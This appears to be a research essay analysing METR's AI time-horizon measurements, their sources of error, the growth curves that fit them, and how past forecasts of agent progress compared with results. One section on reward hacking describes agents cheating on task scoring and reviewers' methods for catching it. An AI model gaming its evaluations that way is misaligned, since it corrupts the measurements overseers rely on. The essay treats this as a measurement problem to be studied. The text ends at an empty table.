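At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon grows 3.2-fold over seven months, 7.4-fold over a year, and about eightfold over the slightly longer period between the two Remote Labor Index results. The table compares this growth with the measures of real work that have results from two dates.

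| Measure | Change in success rate | Actual rise in odds | Rise predicted by METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tasks of 2 to 4 hours (March to October 2026) | 23% to 46% | 2.9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| OpenAI, tasks of 4 to 8 hours (March to October 2026) | 13% to 35% | 3.6-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Remote Labor Index (October 2025 to November 2026) | 2.5% to 41.3% | 27-fold | 8-fold |

OpenAI's figures are on either side of the prediction, but the Remote Labor Index rose much faster than predicted. The slope of 0.6 comes from METR's software tasks. It fits OpenAI's data reasonably well, since the two bands imply slopes of about 0.7 in March and 0.5 in October. Nobody has shown that the slope applies to freelance projects, where length may be a poor guide to difficulty.

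Another weakness of the OpenAI comparison is that researchers choose what to delegate, and people give harder tasks to agents they trust more. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found a nearly tenfold rise over the first half of 2026 in the share of individual users of OpenAI's Codex who made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. If researchers also gave agents harder work within each time band, OpenAI's success rates would understate the improvement.

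The bias could also go the other way. Users learn what agents are good at, stop giving them hopeless tasks and write better instructions, which raises the success rate even if the model stays the same. The Rundown AI points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain some of OpenAI's increase, and EconoTimes reports a similar warning from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could check this by keeping a set of old requests and running every new model on them. The Remote Labor Index works much like this. Its projects stay the same, so changes in delegation can't explain its rise.

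Other signs from inside the companies suggest that agents are quickly becoming more useful. At OpenAI, questions in a main technical support channel declined in 2026, apparently because researchers were asking agents instead, and one team stopped holding office hours because so few people came. In October, agents did an average of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day, 11 times as much as before, although agents that run for longer don't necessarily do more good work. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months. The choice was hypothetical, but few people would make it for a tool that only did well on tests.

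The sharp rise in the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude is harder to interpret. Anthropic weights each task by the time it would take a person and counts it as led by Claude if Claude does most of it from a broad prompt while a person supervises. This standard is easier to meet than OpenAI's, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

The case for a slower rate rests on Naam's 80% horizons, METR's tentative finding about maintainers, and the lack of data on progress in judgment. Only the last is likely to matter for the long-run forecast. Epoch AI warns that the recent acceleration in programming and mathematics may not extend to work that is harder to verify, and METR's evaluation-design task has only one round of results. If METR repeats the task with 2027 models and still gets nothing useful from them, while horizons on its other tasks have grown tenfold, the critics will have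 good evidence that judgment is on a separate, slower trend.

Even for well-defined research tasks, the two readings give different dates for reaching a 40-hour horizon. If the 50% horizon at OpenAI was about two and a half hours in October 2026 and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach 40 hours around the end of 2027. If it was 2 hours and 13 minutes and doubles every five months, as it does when each month has its own slope, it will reach 40 hours in mid-2028.

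## Whether the measurements can support a long extrapolation

Forecasts of steady growth, acceleration and slowdown all start from METR's time horizons, and critics compare real work with the same horizons. How much an error in the horizons matters depends on whether it is the same for every model. Suppose the measured horizon *M* is related to the true horizon *H* by

$$M = c\,H^{a}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \log_2 M = \log_2 c + a\,\log_2 H$$

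The factor *c* moves every model up or down METR's chart by the same distance, which changes the level of the trend but not its slope. If the error grows or shrinks as tasks get longer, the exponent *a* differs from 1, and the measured doubling time is the true doubling time divided by *a*. For example, if *a* is 1.1, horizons that really double every 4.4 months appear to double every 4 months.

An error that affects only the newest models also changes the estimated growth rate, but it changes the long-run rate much less than the recent one. From GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.6, the measured horizon doubled about 14 times in seven years. If one of those doublings came from such an error, the true average doubling time would be about 7% longer. But a year of growth at 3.6 months per doubling contains only 3.3 doublings, and removing one would lengthen the doubling time to 5.1 months.

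### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and none takes a person more than 30 hours. To calculate an interval for a model's horizon, METR draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. It refits the curve to each of many such samples. The spread of the results shows how much the horizon might change with a different set of tasks of the same kind. In its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions, METR calls the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often changing the estimate by a factor of two in either direction.

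The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 (5.3 to 66 hours) extends much further above the 12-hour estimate than below it, because a random draw of tasks can leave out some of the few long ones that the model fails. Adding long tasks narrows the interval. When METR did this in Time Horizon 1.1, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, one fewer than in the smaller original suite.

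Saturation makes the level of the newest models uncertain, so the recent rate of improvement is uncertain too. Malo, Yu and Qiu left out horizons above 16 hours when they estimated the doubling time, which creates a smaller problem. A model whose true horizon is close to 16 hours is left out only if it happens to score well, so the trend looks slightly slower than it is.

### Which tasks are in the suite

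METR has made about 15% of its tasks public, including all five RE-Bench problems in the current suite. Without the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons change by 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 falls from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

Almost all of that drop comes from RE-Bench. Claude Opus 4.5 never succeeded at one of the problems and succeeded at three others in a quarter to a half of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time at three of these four problems and 86% of the time at the other. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate because the problems involve optimization, which Claude Opus 4.6 is especially good at.

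Even so, the result shows how much a few tasks of one kind can change the measured horizon. On the full suite, the horizon more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If removing the public tasks barely changes Opus 4.5's horizon, then the horizon rose by only about a third on the private tasks.

The mix of tasks also affects the growth rate, as the move to Time Horizon 1.1 showed. A doubling time describes progress on a particular mix of tasks, so METR now stresses that it needs to define the range of work it wants to measure.

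Reward hacking also affects some tasks more than others. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several reviewers check the runs found. Its time-horizon page describes this procedure but doesn't give the size of the correction.

Any cheating that reviewers miss makes the measured horizon too long. On long tasks, an agent has more chances to find a flaw in the scoring, and reviewers have more work to read. The best models still fail only a few long tasks, so one or two false successes could move a frontier horizon by hours. If newer models also cheat more skilfully, horizons will appear to grow faster than they really do. Counting detected cheating as failure can make a horizon too short, because an agent that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly.

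### How long the tasks take people

METR's note estimates how noisy the human times are by comparing people who completed the same task. About 80% of single attempts are within a factor of three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. By the same calculation, 80% of averages over four successful attempts would be within a factor of about 1.7.

Even random errors in the recorded task times distort the top of the scale. The longest recorded times are more likely than others to be too high, so the true lengths of those tasks are probably shorter on average. This makes the best models' 50% horizons too long and affects older models less, so growth looks slightly too fast.

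METR estimated the size of the effect in two ways. First, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%. Second, it added known amounts of extra noise to the human times, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested a reduction of about 30% for frontier models, or half a doubling, but METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

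METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even when it comes from one or two people, and does the same with estimates for tasks that nobody completed. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 included the uncertainty in these times, which made the intervals for the horizons 14% wider.

A systematic error in the task times as large as the spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10%, because such an error acts mostly like the factor *c*. For example, if every task took people 2.3 times as long as METR recorded, every model's horizon would be 2.3 times as long and the doubling time would stay the same.

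ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's stronger contractors worked on the harder tasks. If they did, an average professional would need longer for those tasks than METR recorded, while the recorded times for easy tasks would be about right. The measured horizons would then grow more slowly than the true ones.

If the recorded times are correct for tasks of a few minutes but half as long as they should be for tasks of around 12 hours, the horizon would have doubled 8.7 times between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 instead of 7.7. That is about every four months instead of every four and a half. This bias is in the opposite direction to the one from random noise, so the two could partly cancel. METR says its contractors for software tasks had more experience than those for machine learning and cybersecurity, but that doesn't show whether the harder tasks went to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler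 has asked METR for the data needed to check.

The human times for the longer tasks of November 2026 depend even more on judgment, because most of them are estimates, as Faisal reports. If the errors in these estimates were independent, they would largely average out over a few dozen tasks, even if many estimates were wrong by a factor of two or three, but a shared error would not. People often underestimate how long big projects take, and if METR's estimators do so too, the tasks they label as week-long would take a person more than a week. If they underestimate longer projects by a larger factor, the true doubling time is shorter than 3.6 months.

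### Fitting the success curve

The error that METR corrected in March 2026 came from a penalty on steep curves. The fitting procedure should have scored each curve only by how likely it made the observed results, but it also subtracted the square of the slope from the score. This made all the fitted curves a little too flat.

A flatter curve makes a strong model's horizon too long and a weak model's too short. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and the model usually succeeds at them. A flatter curve through those successes falls to 50% at a longer task length. For a weak model, most of the data are failures on tasks beyond its horizon, and a flatter curve through those failures reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The mistake therefore exaggerated both the growth in horizons and the horizons of recent models. The effect was modest, since the correction lowered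 recent 50% horizons by at most 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

Failures on very easy tasks can also flatten the curve, and METR has not fixed this problem. To measure the effect, METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The best-fitting curve became steeper and fell to 50% at a shorter task length. As a result, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results describe a better agent. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

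METR then tried 11 other ways of fitting the results. Some allowed a small chance of failure on any task, however easy, and others made no assumption about the shape of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave recent models shorter 50% horizons, though these generally stayed within the published intervals.

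METR also tested how well each method predicted results on task families left out of the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all models predicted them best. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

Forecasts at 80% success are especially sensitive to this choice, because METR's two-parameter curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR pointed out in its January 2026 note on limitations that a model's 80% horizon can fall even though the model has become no worse at anything. This can happen when the model gets better at tasks near its 20% horizon, where it usually fails, because the improvement flattens the curve.

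The exponential trend in 50% horizons is less sensitive to the choice of success curve. A commenter on *how to game the metr plot*, a LessWrong post, points out that many different curves fit the data reasonably well and still produce an exponential trend. Another commenter cites the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original suite, from 1 hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes, and concludes that there isn't enough data for reliable conclusions. That criticism is fair for a single model's horizon but weaker for the trend, which combines many models.

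### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

A deeper problem is that a doubling of human time doesn't always represent the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found this when they replaced METR's straight line with a flexible curve. They used item response theory, a method for analyzing exams, to give each AI an ability and each task a difficulty, with the chance of success depending on both. Their fuller model also accounts for similarities between tasks in the same family and for repeated runs that tend to give the same result.

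To test whether the extra flexibility helped, they split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They compared a simpler and a fuller version of their model with a baseline similar to METR's, using four scoring rules and three ways of weighting the tasks. Both versions beat the baseline on all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting. Much of the improvement came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of their new estimates fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest AIs, the three methods gave nearly the same success curves.

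The reason is the nearly flat stretch of the difficulty curve between 2 and 30 minutes, which an agent can cross with a small gain in ability. The effect on the growth rate follows from the curve's slope. If *A* is an AI's ability on the same scale as difficulty, and *f* is the difficulty of a task whose human time has logarithm *x*, then the horizon is where *f(x)* = *A*, and

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{dA/dt}{f'(x)}$$

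Where the slope *f′* is half as steep, the horizon doubles in half the time, even if ability improves at the same pace. So a change in the doubling time can come from the tasks instead of the models.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities themselves. After a simple rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published time horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the time horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own model did. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability in software tasks than of task length in hours. This supports the claim that progress has been steady, but makes it riskier to convert the trend into weeks and months of work.

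The translation matters most beyond 30 hours, where Time Horizon 1.1 has no tasks. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same line. If long projects are mostly bundles of shorter ones, as Cotra suggests, the curve of difficulty against task length will flatten, and horizons will grow faster even if ability improves at a steady rate. If long projects demand something that short tasks don't, such as keeping a design consistent for months, the curve could steepen and horizons would grow more slowly. The straight-line method can't detect either change. METR's longer tasks could reveal one, but only if their human times are accurate, because a shared error in those times would also bend the curve.

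In their reanalysis, Nguyen and Fithian assume that the tasks represent real work, that METR measured the human times well, and that a single ability describes each AI. They also caution that the time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to its difficulty outside this suite. They cite Mertens and colleagues (2026), who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

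### Curves that agree on the past

Even perfect measurements would not determine the shape of future growth. The table compares five curves that all pass through 40 hours in November 2026, when the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. The logistic curve here describes growth over time, not success on tasks. It looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling, set at 2,000 hours for this example.

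| Shape of growth | February 2025 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Below zero | 130 hours | 220 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling of 2,000 hours | 40 minutes | 350 hours | 1,400 hours |
| Exponential | 42 minutes | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 1 hour 57 minutes | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
| Simple hyperbola | 8 hours | Infinite since April 2027 | Infinite |

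The longest horizon in METR's results for February 2025 was one hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with an interval from 32 minutes to 1 hour and 46 minutes. The straight line gives a negative horizon, which is impossible, and the simple hyperbola gives one that is far too high. The exponential and logistic curves both fit. The curve whose doubling time shortens is just above the interval, but the 40-hour starting point comes from a different task suite, which could easily account for the difference.

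The exponential and logistic curves differ by only two minutes in February 2025 because a ceiling has almost no effect until the horizon gets close to it. If *E* is the horizon on an exponential curve and *L* is the ceiling, the matching logistic curve gives

$$H = \frac{E}{1 + E/L}$$

When the exponential trend, *E*, is at 2% of the logistic curve's ceiling, *L*, the logistic curve is about 2% lower than the exponential, a gap far too small for METR to detect. When *E* equals *L*, the logistic curve is half as high as the exponential. A forecaster therefore can't estimate a distant ceiling from the early part of the curve.

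METR compared how well different curves fit the time horizons of AI models released from early 2019 to March 2025. The results make a straight line or a hyperbola very unlikely for that period. The horizon could still become infinite later, because growth can speed up much more gently than a hyperbola and still reach infinity at a finite date. The comparison also did not test a change from one exponential rate to another, which is what the faster growth since 2023 or 2024 looks like.

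METR says on its time-horizon page that it doesn't use a logistic trend, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown and because small differences in the data would produce wildly different ceilings. The second reason is a good argument against publishing a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling. Later results can only rule out low ceilings. For example, a 40-hour horizon rules out a 16-hour ceiling.

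The four growth curves in Moss's *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* are just as hard to tell apart. Their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted success rates matched the observed ones almost equally well. So forecasters have to choose between them on other grounds, such as how fast compute can grow or how much AI speeds up its own development.

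The choice of measure can also change which growth curve fits best. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* finds little support so far for superexponential growth in METR's horizons, but more when agents are compared with people's own success rates. Like agents, people fail more often at long tasks, so an agent could match them on a week-long task while succeeding less than half the time. On this measure, the horizon becomes infinite once agents do as well as people at every task length. However, METR gives little weight to its data on people's success rates because the participants had weak incentives to finish long tasks.

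### What would settle the matter

The most direct remedy is to time more people on long tasks. METR could do this for a sample of the tasks and use the results to correct its estimates for the rest. To time one successful attempt at each of 30 week-long tasks, it would need about 60 attempts if half failed, as in the original study. Those attempts would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, almost as much as the 2,529 hours in the whole original study.

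If times and estimates for week-long tasks are as noisy as METR found on its existing tasks, this sample would be enough to measure an error shared across the estimates to within a factor of about 1.6. An error of that size would move a forecast by two and a half months at the recent rate of improvement. Repeating the exercise with 30 month-long tasks would show whether the error grows with task length, but it would take about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

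At an assumed $100 an hour, the two exercises would cost about $240,000 and $1 million, which is very little compared with spending on AI. Finding the people would be harder, because METR would have to hire professionals for a month each, knowing that half might fail, and give them good reasons to keep going. The best agents would also improve in the meantime, since a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about a fifth each month.

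Timing people on the tasks would fix the level of the horizons and expose errors that grow with task length, but METR can learn the future shape of growth only by testing later models. In November 2027, the exponential curve in the table is at 400 hours, and the curve whose doubling time shortens is at 580. METR could not tell them apart if its interval extended a factor of two on either side of the estimate. A year later the curves differ more than 13-fold, but by then METR would need tasks that take people years.

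For work of that length, one person's time may be the wrong measure. Cotra describes a METR colleague's proposal to use the calendar time that a large team would need. A 1,000-hour project that a team could finish in three weeks would then count as a three-week task, while a proof that one mathematician must think about for a year would still count as a one-year task. This would separate projects that are only large from those that are hard to divide. But timing a team costs more than timing one person, so METR would probably have to estimate most team times too.

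Scales of ability, such as Nguyen and Fithian's or the Epoch Capabilities Index, don't depend on how long tasks take people. Researchers can use them to check whether progress is speeding up, provided they keep adding tasks that the best models fail. They still need other evidence to judge when a given ability is enough for a month-long project.

Experts can also judge the quality of the work directly. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on its evaluation-design task, whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Ratings like these can show progress even though METR found none of the designs good enough to use. But METR has too few such tasks to estimate yet how fast models are improving at them.

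## How past forecasts of agent progress have fared

Comparing old forecasts with what happened is a more direct test of whether the trend is predictable. Since March 2025, most published forecasts of METR's time horizon have been too low, usually because forecasters expected growth to stay near its long-run rate. Forecasts of benchmark scores for 2025 were closer, with some too high and others too low. But nearly all these forecasts cover the same two years and the same few measurements, so they provide far fewer independent tests than there are forecasts.

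### Forecasts of the time horizon

In a March 2025 paper, METR extended its long-run trend, in which time horizons double every seven months, and projected a horizon of one work month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031. Those dates are still ahead, but horizons have grown much faster than METR assumed. In January 2026, METR estimated that they had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, compared with 2.4-fold at the projected rate. At that projected rate, horizons would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025 to six to seven hours in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, has a horizon of roughly 40 hours. The month-long horizon would now arrive before late 2028 unless the doubling time lengthened to about 11 months.

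In August 2025, after a year of very fast progress that had seemed possible did not happen, Ryan Greenblatt, who posts on LessWrong, predicted that the horizon would double every 170 days for about two years and reach two weeks (80 hours) around the start of 2028. That rate gives 11 or 12 hours for September 2026 if it starts from METR's measurement of GPT-5 at the time, and 18 hours if it starts from the longer horizon METR later gave GPT-5 on its enlarged suite. Both are less than half of the 40 hours that METR found. At METR's November rate, a model with a two-week horizon would come out around the end of 2026, about a year earlier than Greenblatt expected.

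A commenter on Greenblatt's post asked whether he had read too much into a single model, and the criticism looks fair in hindsight. Another estimate in the post has held up better. Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that agents would do month-long tasks at 80% success by the start of 2028, which required the 80% horizon to double every 96 days. If that horizon was a fifth of the 50% horizon in November 2026, or about eight hours, it would still have to double about every 93 days to reach a month by the start of 2028.

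### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra guessed that the horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, somewhat above the long-run trend. Cotra's 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th percentile was about 40.

This forecast wasn't unusually cautious. In an informal poll in late 2025, ten METR staff gave an average probability of 29% that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra also had a good record, placing third among 421 people in a forecasting survey for 2025.

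By 5 March, after METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra now guessed that the task length at which agents succeed half the time would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, for the kind of software tasks in METR's suite. Cotra added that METR might struggle to build tasks hard enough to measure this. METR did build longer tasks, but for most of them it only estimated how long a person would take.

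Cotra's January forecast and the March forecast were both for the end of December. The 40 hours that METR reported in November is at the top of the January range, 1.7 times the January median and two fifths of the March figure. METR dates horizons by a model's release, so the 40 hours applies to September, when GPT-6 Astra was released. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months after that, the frontier would be near 80 hours by the end of the year, much closer to the March forecast than to the January one, though still below it.

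The change of task suite makes the comparison less certain. When METR last changed its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by more than half, and a shift that large could put the outcome well inside Cotra's January range or well outside it. Cotra's January forecast for the Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem, and it was also too low, by about four months of progress. Cotra guessed that the best score would reach 169 by the end of 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November.

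### The rates that forecasters assumed

Other forecasters made similar errors. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, had assumed a current doubling time of 5.5 months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5, partly because METR's enlarged task suite showed faster growth.

A panel surveyed from 20 April 2026 was slower to adjust. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster (someone who has done very well in forecasting tournaments) expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. If METR's November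 results imply a horizon of about eight hours, both median forecasts were less than half the level reached with six weeks of the year left.

Traders on a prediction market did better. In March 2026, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026* implied a median of about 3.9 months. The question is copied from AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2026. It uses the best-fitting rate on 31 December, and a new task suite counts only if it is a clear successor of comparable difficulty. People could disagree about whether METR's longer tasks qualify.

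The table compares these forecasts by doubling time. For Cotra and the panel, this is the doubling time needed to get from the starting horizon to the median forecast.

| Forecaster | Date | Doubling time assumed or implied |
|---|---|---|
| METR, long-run trend | March 2025 | 7 months |
| ryan_greenblatt | August 2025 | 5.6 months |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 5.3 months |
| Manifold, median | March 2026 | 3.9 months |
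| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts and superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 7 months |
| METR's result | November 2026 | 3.6 months (2.1 to 4.9) |

Every forecast in the table predicted slower progress than METR's central estimate. The market and Kokotajlo and Lifland's revised estimates are inside METR's interval, and the other four are outside it. Apart from the panel's, the forecasts got closer to METR's estimate over time, but the later forecasters had already seen part of the growth they were forecasting, which makes the improvement less impressive.

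At least one forecast of a slowdown has failed too. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* recalled predicting that models would fall behind even the slower, older trend before they reached tasks of 8 to 16 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, well ahead of that trend. The LessWrong post on tenfold growth predicted that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, and that forecast is still unresolved.

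### Benchmark scores for 2025

AI Digest's survey for 2025 asked people to forecast end-of-year scores on several benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the forecasts with the results. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

The table shows the four benchmarks that test agents. Cybench consists of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code's performance and a score of 1 matches a human expert's. Errors are in log-odds so that misses at different points on the percentage scale are comparable.

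| Benchmark | Score when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Error in log-odds | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Not a percentage | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.55 too high | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.03 too low | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.57 too low | 86% |

The computer-use forecast was therefore about as accurate as the one for SWE-bench Verified and much more accurate than the one for Cybench. Respondents who expected low OSWorld scores often argued that language models were weak at interpreting images. Epoch AI thinks they gave this too much weight, since an agent can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface. The OSWorld result is less reliable than the others because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

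Epoch AI suggests two reasons why the Cybench forecasts were so far off. Some respondents hadn't extrapolated the existing trend and argued only that the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking ability. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents expected companies to train hard for a benchmark they used in advertising, and their forecasts were too high.

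In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues used a statistical method to forecast agents' scores for the same date. They extrapolated the trend in models' head-to-head ratings by release date, then converted the ratings into scores on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench. They predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026. They warned that this might be too low because the method ignored the gains from letting models reason for longer. The forecast was six points too high, almost the same error as the survey's.

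### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted that by the middle of that year agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, and 65% on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark. According to tdko, the best score on SWE-bench Verified was about 64% when the scenario came out and 75% in August, shortly before the deadline. That rise was 45% of the predicted gain, measured in log-odds. By the end of the year, agents had reached 80.9%, still short of the prediction. They had passed 65% on OSWorld by then, a few months later than predicted.

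The scenario's curve for the 80% time horizon was further off. It showed about four hours at the end of 2025, but the longest measured horizon was still 1.5 hours in April 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview's was just over three hours. One of the scenario's forecasters replied to tdko that the curve was a simplified version of their model, and that GPT-5's result didn't strongly contradict the full version.

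In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress with their scenario. In February 2026 they estimated that progress on quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace when they grouped predictions by category. When they counted every prediction equally, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and a later regrading in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave 70% to 90%. They were grading their own work, but their conclusion that they had predicted progress too fast doesn't flatter them.

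The forecasters have since shortened their timelines again. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written after METR's assessment of Anthropic, calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had projected for five months later. The forecasters all now expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given a 50% chance of that happening before 2029. The new forecast depends heavily on METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which readers can't check.

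### Extrapolation and judgment

In a backtest, Malo and colleagues fitted a line to the horizons of frontier models released in 2023 and 2024 and used it to predict the horizons of eight released afterwards. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is 1.85 doublings, or about eight months of progress at the rate since 2023.

The eight misses in the same direction amount to little more than one, because all eight models came after the same change of pace and METR measured them on the same tasks. The early data also included the flat stretch between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which made the predicted line less steep.

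In October 2026, Malo and colleagues also extended their trend lines past the data, which covered models released up to April, though they didn't present the result as a forecast. They calculated that the horizon would reach a work week around December 2026 if the trend since 2023 continued, or in November 2027 if progress followed the trend since 2019. METR reported a horizon of about a work week on 20 November 2026, so the recent trend was right to within a few months and the long-run trend was about a year too slow.

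The accuracy of simple extrapolation therefore depended on where the trend line started. The same is true of the rates METR published in January 2026. Applied to Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes in November 2025, those rates give the following horizons ten months later.

| Trend fitted to models released since | Doubling time | Horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 16 hours |
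| 2023 | 131 days | 27 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 57 hours |

GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours is almost exactly midway between the last two on a logarithmic scale. Averaging the two recent rates would have beaten nearly all the experts, but that choice is clearly right only in hindsight. In January, the flat stretch of 2023 and 2024 was a reason to distrust the fastest rate.

Forecasters who used their judgment generally expected some return to the old rate. Todd says in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that many of his 2025 forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the faster one, and that progress followed the faster one. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems to have expected a full return to the old rate. Cotra's adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

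Forecasters can also overreact to a single model. OpenAI's o3 sharply raised the best score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at the end of 2024. The median forecast made before o3 was announced was about 30% too low, while the median afterwards was about 10% too high. Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5 may have been a similar overreaction in the other direction.

In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 made more aggressive benchmark forecasts than the others but weren't significantly more or less accurate (p = 0.39). Even when progress is fast, a bullish forecaster can overestimate it. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Kokotajlo's worst result in the survey was on RE-Bench, where he predicted faster progress than occurred.

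Whether forecasts were too low or too high also depends on what was being forecast. The survey's median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. But in Naam's comparison, *AI 2027* overestimated by a factor of 111 the length of the research tasks that agents at OpenAI could complete at 80% success, though impossible requests may account for part of the gap.

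### How often the ranges were right

A forecaster is well calibrated if 80% of their 80% intervals contain the result. In AI Digest's survey, about 83% of the 552 valid intervals for the four agent benchmarks contained the result, compared with only 58% of the 111 intervals for revenue. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, so the benchmark count may use the older figure.

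The 552 intervals cover only four outcomes, so the 83% hit rate is only weak evidence of good calibration. If Cybench scores had risen more slowly, dozens of misses would have been hits. Fewer than half of the respondents gave intervals, and those who did may have thought harder about their uncertainty than the rest.

There is even less evidence on forecasts of time horizons. METR's November result is at the edge of Cotra's January range, which was meant to contain the outcome only 60% of the time. Todd predicted an 80% horizon of six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of about five to nine hours, and METR's curve implies eight. METR's forecast range for month-long tasks will prove wrong unless growth slows sharply.

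It takes about 30 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 80% intervals are right 80% of the time from one whose intervals are right only 60% of the time. The forecasts here cover only five outcomes: the growth of one time-horizon series and the scores on four agent benchmarks at the end of a single year. These outcomes aren't independent, because the same new models raised all of them. OSWorld is the only computer-use benchmark, and none of the five outcomes measures how agents perform on live websites.

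### Forecasts that would separate the four views

The past forecasts mostly tested whether growth would continue at the old rate or a faster one. The four views differ on what happens after that, which the forecasts didn't test. To distinguish between the views, forecasters need at least two measurements on fixed tasks, one of METR's time horizon and one of real work.

OpenAI could provide the second by running later models on the requests its researchers made in October 2026. That month, agents succeeded without help at an estimated 35% of requests that would take a person four to eight hours. The table shows what each view would predict for a year later, assuming METR's usual slope of 0.6. The acceleration row assumes each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the final row assumes the horizon on real work doubles every ten months.

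| View | METR horizon, November 2027 | Success on the saved requests |
|---|---|---|
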